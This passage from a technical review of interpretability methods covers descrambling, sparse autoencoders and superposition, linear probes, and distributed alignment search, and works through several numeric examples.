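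For the second layer, they also made W₂ smooth along the hidden dimension, then computed its singular value decomposition. This breaks a matrix into pairs of patterns, where each input pattern produces one output pattern with its own strength. The input patterns were slightly distorted sine waves, and the output patterns resembled Chebyshev polynomials, which are often used to approximate functions. Only the simpler polynomials appeared, so the network could produce only fairly smooth distance distributions. This would explain how it avoids fitting the noise.

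As further evidence, Amey and colleagues found the same interpretation in each of 100 independently trained networks, apart from details such as signs, phases and circular shifts of the hidden positions. They also built a replica from two ordinary digital filters and a matrix that turned the filtered signal into distances. The replica performed about as well as the network, although the filters needed occasional adjustment.

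### The closed form

Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024) show in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling* that the best P can be written down without an optimiser. The score can be rearranged as

‖DPS‖² = Tr(PᵀDᵀDPSSᵀ)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix SSᵀ describes how the hidden signals vary, and its eigenvectors are their principal components, if the mean is not subtracted first. The matrix DᵀD measures roughness. Its eigenvectors are waves, and smoother waves have smaller eigenvalues.

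The minimum pairs the largest principal component with the smoothest wave, the second largest with the second smoothest, and so on. Suppose two components have variances of 9 and 1, and two waves have roughnesses of 0.1 and 4. Giving the smooth wave to the large component costs 9 × 0.1 + 1 × 4 = 4.9, while the opposite pairing costs 36.1. If U contains the principal components in descending order of variance and T contains the waves in ascending order of roughness, the solution is

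P = TUᵀ

Descrambling is therefore PCA followed by a fixed rule for displaying the result. Uᵀ computes the principal component coordinates, and T represents each one as a wave chosen without looking at the network.

This matters most when the inputs to the layer are isotropic, meaning that they are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and equal variances. The principal components of the hidden signals then come from the weights alone. Writing the singular value decomposition of the weights as W₁ = UΣVᵀ gives

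PW₁ = TUᵀUΣVᵀ = TΣVᵀ

The matrix U, which contains the hidden layer's own patterns, has cancelled out, and the waves in T have replaced it. The input patterns V and their strengths Σ still come from the network. Any weight matrix, even a random one, would show waves after this procedure.

DEERNet's inputs aren't isotropic, but Sule and colleagues prove that the result holds approximately when isotropic noise dominates the signal. For other inputs, PW₁ = T(UᵀW₁), so the method still describes the hidden dimension in terms of waves from T.

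Sule and colleagues also compared ways of computing P for DEERNet. The closed form and three versions of the optimiser gave different matrices P but nearly identical descrambled weights. In the raw matrix, 79 per cent of the norm lay outside a narrow band of hidden frequencies. This fell to 5.9 per cent with the original optimiser and 1.0 per cent with the closed form. They prefer the closed form partly because of this sharper band. However, the sharpness may be weak evidence about filtering, since an exact solution assigns the lowest hidden frequencies to the components with the most variance.

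### What survives of the DEERNet reading

The descrambling matrix P acts only on the hidden dimension, so it doesn't change how the network treats its inputs and outputs. P is a rotation, so PW₁x has the same length as W₁x. If the first layer suppresses a constant baseline or a rapid oscillation, that suppression doesn't depend on P. A decoder can test for both kinds of suppression by feeding in a constant signal and a range of pure oscillations, then measuring the length of W₁x.

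Sule and colleagues were concerned that the notch filter might come from D or the training data, so they ran a different check. They treated DEERNet as a linear network and used the physics of the experiment to work out which input patterns its first layer should have. The predicted and trained patterns had similar cubic streaks in their Fourier transforms. They take this as support for part of the filter interpretation, and it doesn't involve P. The comparison is better evidence for the cubic relation than for the notch.

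The claim that the layer takes the cube root of each frequency is weaker, because it compares input frequencies with hidden frequencies. T assigns the hidden frequencies by order of variance, so they aren't frequencies at which the hidden neurons vary. The comparison supports only a relation between an input pattern's rank and its frequency. For the same reason, the waves in PW₁ aren't evidence that the hidden signal stays in the time domain.

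The polynomials in the second layer are more secure. If W₂ = UΣVᵀ is now the decomposition of the second weight matrix, rotating the hidden dimension gives

W₂P⁻¹ = UΣ(PV)ᵀ

Amey and colleagues state that singular vectors become informative only after descrambling, but this can't be true of the output patterns in U, which descrambling hasn't changed. Sule and colleagues found similar curves by computing the principal components of the second layer's signals directly. The curves resembled orthogonal polynomials, but each seemed to combine several neighbouring Chebyshev polynomials, so calling them Chebyshev polynomials is only approximate.

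The sine waves on the hidden side of W₂ are less trustworthy because Amey and colleagues chose P partly to make W₂ smooth along that dimension. If we add their two smoothness scores, the total has the same form as before, with the rows of W₂ as extra signals, so the solution again describes the hidden dimension in terms of the waves in T.

The agreement between the 100 networks is also limited evidence that their hidden codes are similar. All of the networks used the same D, so they would share the waves in T even if their hidden codes had nothing in common. They still differ in signs, phases and circular shifts, which this smoothness score can't detect. Agreement on the input patterns of W₁ and the output patterns of W₂ would be more informative, although shared training data could produce some of it.

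The replica shows that filtering followed by a linear transformation can solve the task, but not that DEERNet solves it this way. Amey and colleagues fitted the transformation to known pairs of signals and distance distributions by regularised least squares, rather than taking it from the network. A stronger test would replace only the first layer of the trained network with the proposed filters, convert their output to the hidden code that the second layer takes as input, and compare the results with those of the original network.

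There may not have been a hidden order to recover. Sule and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network under simplifying assumptions, where W₁ = RΛ₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UΛ₂Rᵀ throughout training. The diagonal matrices Λ₁ and Λ₂ change, but the rotation R keeps its initial random value. In such a network, the random initialisation sets the hidden axes, and smoothing replaces them with a more convenient set. DEERNet's activation function makes its neuron axes special, but it doesn't put the neurons in order or make smoothness across them meaningful.

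Anyone who uses descrambling should therefore also run it on a random weight matrix of the same size, with the same inputs. If similar waves appear, the waves from the trained network aren't evidence of anything training produced.

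## Separating more concepts than there are dimensions

A language model's residual stream has a few thousand dimensions, but probably many more concepts can affect the next word. The model may therefore use superposition, storing more feature directions than it has dimensions. If it does, no choice of axes can separate all the concepts, so PCA, ICA and varimax can't recover them all.

### Why no rotation is enough

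Suppose n concepts share a layer of d dimensions, with n greater than d. The activation vector x is again a sum of concept directions, now written in matrix form with noise added:

x = Dz + noise

where z lists the strengths of the n concepts and the columns of D are their directions. Researchers call D the dictionary and z the code.

In the noiseless case, no linear map M can recover all n concepts up to order and scale. If one did, MD would only reorder and rescale the concepts, so it would have rank n. But D maps the concepts into d dimensions, so the rank of MD is at most d, which is less than n. This also rules out rotations, since they are linear maps.

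Superposition still works for the network as long as few concepts are active together. Measuring concept i by the dot product of its direction with x gives

dᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σⱼ zⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other concepts and represents their interference. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit directions is typically about 0.036 in size. If 40 other concepts are active with strength 1, the interference is about √40 × 0.036 = 0.23, which is small next to a concept of strength 1. With 1,000 active concepts it would be about 1.1, enough to drown the concept out.

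Methods for separating superposed concepts therefore assume sparsity, meaning that at most m entries of z are nonzero for any input. This assumption replaces the independence assumption in ICA, so the concepts can be correlated as long as they occur in varied enough combinations.

### When a sparse code is unique

Even if D is known exactly, there are d equations for n unknowns, so infinitely many codes z produce the same x. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard condition for a sparse code to be unique. An m-sparse code is unique if the spark of D, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2m.

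To prove this, suppose two m-sparse codes z and z′ produce the same vector. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries. If the codes differed, 2m or fewer columns of D would be linearly dependent, which a spark above 2m rules out. Conversely, if 2m or fewer columns are dependent, we can rearrange their equation to have at most m terms on each side, which gives two different m-sparse codes for the same vector.

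The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of vectors. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1, and random directions reach this maximum with probability one. A noiseless vector determines its active concepts uniquely if there are fewer of them than half the spark, so in 768 dimensions it could determine up to 384. Real layers won't come close to this, because noise can make two quite different codes fit almost equally well. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also intractable.

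A small example has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (0, 1), d₂ = (0.87, −0.5), d₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

Any two of the three directions are linearly independent, but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. This is above 2 but not above 4, so the condition holds for one active concept and fails for two. The vector (0.87, −0.5) has only one code with a single active concept, (0, 1, 0). With two active concepts, the codes (1, 0.4, 0), (0.6, 0, −0.4) and (0, −0.6, −1) all produce the vector (0.35, 0.8), so the vector alone doesn't determine which code produced it. Forbidding negative strengths would leave only the first of these three codes, but this helps only if the decoder already knows the directions.

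### Recovering the directions

When one concept is active at a time, the activation vectors in this example lie on three lines through the origin, and those lines are the concept directions. When two are active at a time, the vectors fill the plane. The rotation ambiguity then returns, because turning all three directions by 20 degrees would give a dictionary that represents every vector equally well, still with at most two active concepts and no negative strengths.

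Recovering D therefore takes a suitable spark and data that reveal the directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that gives a sufficient amount of data. Suppose two dictionaries both have a spark above 2m, and both reproduce a certain set of vectors exactly with m-sparse codes. If the set is varied enough, the dictionaries must be the same up to the order and scale of their columns, including their signs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with

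m × (n choose m)²

vectors. That is only 9 for three concepts with one active at a time. For 4,096 concepts with 40 active, it is a number with almost 200 digits. Smaller sets may be enough, but the theorem can't certify a dictionary from any realistic amount of data.

Recovering the concepts depends on which combinations of them appear in the data, as well as on the number of vectors. If "red" and "round" always appeared together in the same proportion, one direction for the pair would fit the data with fewer active entries than two separate directions.

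### How a sparse autoencoder works

Classical dictionary learning searches for the best code separately for each input, which is too slow for the millions or billions of tokens that researchers use with language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network, the encoder, that predicts the code in one step. A second matrix, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector:

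z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts W, D and the offsets b and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards codes with few active entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every entry of z and double every column, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser. The penalty also shrinks the entries that remain active. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries.

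To use the trained autoencoder, a researcher runs an activation vector through the encoder and notes which entries of the output are active. The inputs that most strongly activate an entry suggest a description of it. Adding the entry's column of D to the activations, or subtracting it, tests what the entry does. Some entries are useless because they almost never activate. According to Barez and colleagues, these can make up 10 to 50 per cent of a poorly tuned dictionary.

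The one-step encoder can miss concepts even when D is correct. In the plane, suppose the encoder takes the dot product of each direction with x and applies ReLU. For the code (1, 0.4, 0), the dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the encoder returns (0.8, 0, 0), which understates the first concept and misses the second. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show similar examples in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* and argue that autoencoders of this kind recover all the concepts only under extreme sparsity, when two or more concepts are almost never active at once.

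Their analysis omits the sparsity penalty, which weakens the positive half of that conclusion. Suppose a plane contains four concepts along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A ReLU autoencoder with these directions reconstructs every vector exactly, but so does one with all four directions rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated autoencoder represents (1, 0) as 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71), which takes two active entries, while the original needs only one. Sparse concepts are therefore not enough to determine the axes, because training must also favour sparse codes.

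Even if only one dictionary fits, training may not find it, because the loss has many local optima. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) propose a training algorithm that adjusts each entry's offset to control how often it activates. They prove that training with this algorithm recovers every concept direction when the activations are sparse, nonnegative mixtures drawn from their statistical model, but nobody knows how closely real activations follow this model. They also report that the algorithm finds more consistent features than the usual methods on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

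### What remains ambiguous

The order of the entries is arbitrary, as in any hidden layer. Fixing the column length removes the scale ambiguity. Requiring the codes to be positive determines the sign of each entry, but a concept with two poles, such as hot and cold, then needs two entries with opposite directions.

A harder problem is how finely the dictionary divides concepts. An entry in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". Both dictionaries may describe the activations well, but no permutation or rescaling turns one into the other.

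Sparsity can also distort general concepts. Suppose one entry represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short", which should activate both. The autoencoder can activate one fewer entry if the column for "short" also includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The general entry then stays at zero for "short", though it works for other words. Researchers call this absorption, and it makes the general entry an unreliable detector. Someone who checks only the entry's strongest activations won't notice the exceptions, but comparing it with a probe for words that start with S can reveal them.

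### Agreement between separately trained autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the entries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

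Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Adding more runs slowly increased the number of entries with a match, but with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical Pythia dictionary still appeared in no other run. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced it.

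Many of the unshared entries were readable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it would activate. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and activated on short groups of characters inside longer words. Entries found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run misses some readable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

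Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They also match entries with the Hungarian algorithm, but report the average absolute cosine similarity of all matched decoder columns, which was about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. Matched entries with similar directions also had similar descriptions. When a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

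These results conflict less than they seem. An average can be high even when many pairs fall below a strict threshold, and Song and colleagues didn't require the encoder vectors to match. They also chose the training settings that gave the most agreement, so 0.80 is closer to the best result than a typical one. The findings do differ on which design is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Differences in layers, dictionary sizes and tuning could explain this, but neither study settles the question. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that such differences make it harder to draw conclusions about how well sparse autoencoders work.

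Agreement between runs also depends on how common a feature is. In the Pythia dictionaries of Song and colleagues, the rarest entries had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs and the most frequent 0.96. Their simulations suggest that this is because common concepts take up a disproportionate share of a small dictionary. When a dictionary had too few entries for all the concepts, the number representing a group of concepts grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many entries. Dictionaries are most likely to omit rare concepts or represent them differently each time, and these concepts may matter most in a safety audit.

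Dictionaries trained with different seeds can agree poorly with each other even when they recover the true concepts well. In another simulation, with 80 true concepts and 160 entries, the dictionaries matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77. The extra entries had no concept to represent, so they could differ freely between runs. With 800 concepts and only 80 entries, average similarity was lower, at 0.75 with the true directions and 0.60 between dictionaries. The true number of concepts is rarely known, so it is better to check agreement entry by entry than to rely on the average. An entry that recurs across seeds is a much better candidate for interpretation than one that appears in a single run.

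### Stable directions and unstable codes

Two autoencoders can learn the same directions and still identify different concepts in the same input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different entries. For example, three different codes produce the vector (0.35, 0.8) in the plane from the same directions.

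The paper identifies three obstacles to agreement and changes the standard TopK autoencoder to address each one.

- **Positive codes.** Representing opposite poles with separate entries uses up the dictionary and gives it pairs of columns that point in opposite directions. The remedy is to keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative.
- **Similar directions.** If concepts that occur together have nearly dependent directions, a small reconstruction error can hide a large difference in the code. The remedy is a training penalty that pushes such directions towards right angles.
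- **A simple encoder.** One matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off is often too crude to find the best code. The remedy is to refine the code over five steps, each of which takes the previous code into account.

The condition behind the second change is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. Spark requires only that Dz isn't zero when z is the difference between two sparse codes. This condition also keeps Dz away from zero, so noise can't easily confuse the codes. Checking every possible combination of concepts would take too long, so the paper considers only combinations that occur in the data. It proves that two autoencoders that meet this condition and reconstruct the data well have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign. The concepts must also vary in strength, and no two can always occur together.

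The table shows the agreement between runs as the changes accumulate. Direction agreement is the average cosine similarity after matching. Code agreement is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder | Directions, synthetic data | Codes, synthetic data | Directions, Pythia-160M | Codes, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
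| Signed codes | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Signed codes, penalty and five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the three changes together produced almost perfect agreement. Part of the improvement came from the design of the test. The true concepts had both positive and negative strengths, so a positive-only dictionary needed two entries for each concept, but it had only 4,096 entries for 4,096 concepts.

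The results for Pythia are much less encouraging. Each input has about 40 active entries. Two standard runs share roughly 23 of them, and two runs with signed codes share roughly 31. The five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the least agreement between runs, so better reconstruction does not guarantee a more reliable reading. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations don't fit the sparse model well enough.

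Wang and colleagues address the arbitrary order of the entries. During training, their autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations using only the entries up to a randomly drawn cut-off, which encourages it to put the most useful entries first. Their theorem states that the best solution lists the true concepts from most to least common if the spark is above 2m, the codes are nonnegative, and no two concepts are equally frequent.

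In a simulation with 100 concepts, the ordered dictionary matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for a standard autoencoder. The rank correlation between the learned and true orders was 0.73, compared with 0.02 for the standard autoencoder. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, ordering made the early entries more stable but lowered the average stability compared with Matryoshka autoencoders, which order groups of entries instead of single entries. A consistent order would make it easier to carry labels from one run to the next, but the labels would still have to come from another source.

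### Readable features in untrained networks

Readable features do not by themselves show that a dictionary has recovered concepts the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. Across many model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights, the autoencoders often had reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

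An autoencoder can find readable features even in a random network, probably because the network's activations still depend on the text. If the network produces similar vectors wherever the word "often" occurs, the autoencoder can find a readable "often" feature, even though the network has learned nothing about the word. A readable feature therefore doesn't prove that the information came from training.

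Agreement between seeds could have the same weakness, since two autoencoders might both find a feature for the word "often" in a random network. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised networks and measuring how abstract the features are. A decoder can randomise a copy of the model, train an autoencoder on it with the same settings, and compute the same scores. If the scores match those from the trained model, the features' readability is not evidence that the model learned concepts. Features that respond to one idea in many wordings should be harder to find in a random network than features for single words.

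### Pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts

Well-chosen data can remove the superposition problem for some concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, train an autoencoder on the differences between the activation vectors of paired inputs, such as a social media post and a reply to it. If the two inputs have codes z and z̃, the difference between their vectors is

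x̃ − x = D(z̃ − z)

Subtracting the representations of two paired inputs cancels any concept that has the same strength in both. The layer may store 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, but if only 50 of them ever change within a pair, the differences involve only 50 columns of D.

If the pairs in the example of three directions in a plane differ only in the first two concepts, their differences depend on only two independent directions. A linear map can then separate those two concepts, even though no linear map could separate all three.

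The method uses a linear encoder and decoder, with a limit on the average sum of the code's absolute values. Joshi and colleagues first prove that reconstruction without this limit recovers the changes up to an invertible linear map. The proof assumes that concepts are directions, that those of the changing concepts are linearly independent, and that the changes vary enough to span all of these concepts. If the combinations of concepts that change together also vary enough, requiring sparse codes leaves only the concepts' order and scale undetermined. Nobody has to label the pairs or know what changed in them, whereas the filtered datasets of Rajendran and colleagues require someone to select inputs for each concept.

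Each column of the trained decoder is a direction that a researcher can add to the activations to change one concept. Joshi and colleagues report that this method steers Llama-3.1 embeddings accurately on both semi-synthetic and real language data.

The choice of pairs determines which concepts the method can find. A concept that never changes within a pair doesn't affect the differences, so the method can't detect it. If replies were always shorter and angrier than the original posts, and the two changes were always in the same proportion, the autoencoder would return a single direction for both length and anger.

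## Learning the decoding from labels and interventions

A decoder who can label inputs or change activations can look for one chosen concept without first separating all the others.

### Linear probes and changes of code

A linear probe estimates the probability that an input has a concept from its activation vector h:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to fit labelled examples. Now suppose an invertible matrix A changes the code, so that h becomes Ah. Replacing w by A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, gives the same score for every input:

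(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

Every probe for the old code therefore has a counterpart for the new code with the same predictions and the same training loss. If the examples determine a single best probe, a probe retrained on the new code makes the same predictions, even for new inputs and even when the rotation is unknown.

Many probes fit the examples equally well if there are fewer examples than dimensions, or if a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Gradient descent then tends to favour probes with small weights, and which probes have small weights depends on the encoding.

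Regularisers penalise large weights, and the penalty can change when the code is rotated or stretched. In a two-neuron network, a probe for "red" has the weights (1, 0), which become (0.71, 0.71) after a 45-degree rotation. The sum of squared weights is 1 in both cases, so rotation does not change a squared (L2) penalty. The sum of absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41, so an absolute (L1) penalty is lower on the original axes. Stretching the code does change the squared penalty. If the first neuron's original activations are divided by 10, the probe needs the weights (10, 0) to give the same output, and the penalty rises from 1 to 100.

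| Training of the probe | Changes of code that leave its predictions the same |
|---|---|
| No penalty, enough varied examples | Any invertible linear map |
| Squared penalty | Rotations |
| Squared penalty, after whitening | Any invertible linear map |
| Squared penalty, after standardising each coordinate | Permutations and nonzero rescalings |
| Absolute penalty | Permutations and sign flips |

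Whitening helps because the whitened versions of h and Ah differ only by a rotation. The absolute penalty helps test whether a concept lies close to the neuron axes. If a probe trained with this penalty is accurate using only a few neurons, but needs many coordinates after a random rotation, the concept probably lies close to those axes.

### What labels leave open

Labels solve the rotation problem only for labelled concepts. Suppose 50 probes find 50 independent directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The axes of the remaining 4,046 dimensions are still unknown, and a rotation of those dimensions has about 8.2 million free angles, compared with 8.4 million for the whole stream.

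A probe's weights also differ from the direction in which the network stores the concept. Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "round" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads redness and ignores roundness has the weights (1, −0.75). Adding those weights to the activations would raise redness by 1.56 and lower roundness by 0.94. Changing redness alone requires adding a multiple of red's direction instead. If the concepts are uncorrelated, multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the concept's direction up to scale.

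### Probes that compute the concept themselves

A probe with hidden layers can find concepts that a linear probe misses, but it may be computing a concept that the network never computed. In the two-neuron network, a linear probe can't read "either red or round but not both", while a probe with one hidden layer can compute it. The second probe's success would not mean that the network represents this property as a separate concept.

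A strong probe can also memorise its labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trains the same kind of probe to predict the tags. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe scores 95 per cent on parts of speech and 60 per cent on random tags, while a deeper probe scores 96 and 93. The deeper probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity is 3 points and the linear probe's is 35, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech.

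Control tasks measure memorisation, so they don't rule out a probe that computes a concept from other concepts. Later remedies included plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity, measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help, and training probes without labels. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) review these remedies in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and conclude that the field never settled how strong a probe should be.

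The decoder has to be limited in what it can compute. If every input produces a different activation vector, an unlimited decoder could recover the input and then compute any concept from it. It would find every concept in every layer, even in a network with random weights. A reasonable limit is to allow the decoder only the kind of operation that the network applies next. Transformer blocks first normalise the residual stream and multiply it by a matrix, so a linear probe is a natural choice there.

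### Codes that resist decoding

Weak probes, by contrast, may fail to extract information that a layer contains. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that some codes have no efficient decoder. Their argument relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, cryptographers believe, infeasible to reverse.

Suppose a network computes a one-way function and its last layer contains no information about the input beyond the function's output. That output may determine the input completely, but decoding the input from it would require inverting the function, which is computationally infeasible. If the network instead encrypted its input with a suitable scheme, decoding even a single bit of the input would be infeasible.

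This argument shows that such a network can exist, assuming the cryptography is secure, but not that training produces one. Marshall and Kirchner found some redundancy in the code of a trained image autoencoder, so that code fell short of the optimum their argument assumes. The argument also covers only one layer, and earlier layers may still hold the input in readable form. The network's later layers are also an efficient computation, so they couldn't use the hidden information either unless their weights contained something like a decryption key.

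A failed probe is evidence that one kind of decoder can't recover the concept, but the concept may still be present. Testing whether the network uses the concept requires an intervention, even when a probe succeeds.

### Swapping part of a representation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use interventions to find the rotation as well as to test it. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a causal model, which is a small program with named intermediate variables that might describe how the network solves a task. The search has five steps:

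1. Choose a layer, a variable in the causal model, and the number of dimensions k that might store it.
2. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record the layer's activations for both.
3. Rotate both vectors with a matrix R, replace k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
4. Run the rest of the network on the changed vector. Make the same swap in the causal model by giving the variable its value from the source, and compare the two outputs.
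5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the outputs agree as often as possible over many pairs. The network's weights stay fixed.

If k is 1 and the unit vector v is the chosen axis, the changed activation vector is

h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because it starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm and then looks for that algorithm in the network.

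Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network that computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

which is the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and this happens only when both inputs are 1.

Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and h₁ stores p. Replacing p with its source value in the causal model gives "1 and 1", which is true. Replacing h₁ with its source value in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If we first undo the 20-degree rotation, the two vectors become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of the base vector with that of the source vector then gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true", which matches the causal model.

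There are 16 possible pairs of base and source. Swapping along the correct axis matches the causal model on all 16, while swapping h₁, which is a wrong axis, matches on 15. These scores should be compared with the baseline of swapping nothing, which matches on 12 because most of the answers are "false". A perfect score doesn't determine the axis exactly, since any axis within 3 degrees of the correct one also matches on all 16 pairs.

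### Results with distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a network that receives four objects w, x, y and z and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z). People might solve this by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found subspaces for both judgements with 100 per cent accuracy, where chance is about 50 per cent. Searching over groups of individual neurons gave 60 per cent, and using the neuron axes closest to the learned rotation gave 73 per cent.

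They also trained a second rotation inside the subspace for w = x to find the identity of w. Its accuracy was about 50 per cent, so the layer seems to store whether the objects match but not which objects they are.

The same check had a different result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, as in "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word implies the second, again with 100 per cent accuracy. But a second rotation separated this subspace into the identities of the two words with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy, so the network may compute the relation later from the two words. A subspace can therefore score perfectly for a concept even if it stores only the information used to compute that concept.

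These are the best results from three searches, measured on the same data that guided the searches, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The decoder also has to fix the size of each subspace beforehand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this choice by learning a mask, which gives each rotated coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to swap.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights. It found nothing in small networks, which they take as a sign that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure. But its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. This is a reason for caution, because a large enough layer contains many accidental mechanisms that the search can exploit.

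### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change the output as intended through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has three hidden neurons and copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

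Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, and we swap along the axis (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons. The base vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third neuron would give the same output. The swap along the combined axis turns a difference in the first neuron into a change in the second, which is always 0 when the network runs normally.

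Their test for this removes the null part of an axis, the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero, and repeats the swap. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on information that the network can't use. The null part can be large in a feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, because the 3,072-dimensional hidden space contains a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions that has no effect on the block's output.

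The test used sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model passes along whether the repeated name came first or second. DAS searched for this position signal in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows what percentage of the model's average preference for the correct name each swap removed, and how often the answer changed to the wrong name. A removal above 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed.

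| What was swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS axis in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same axis without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS axis in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same axis without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Of the two axes, only the one in the residual stream passes the test. The feed-forward result is also suspicious because intervening on one axis of that layer removed almost half of the preference, while swapping the entire layer removed none.

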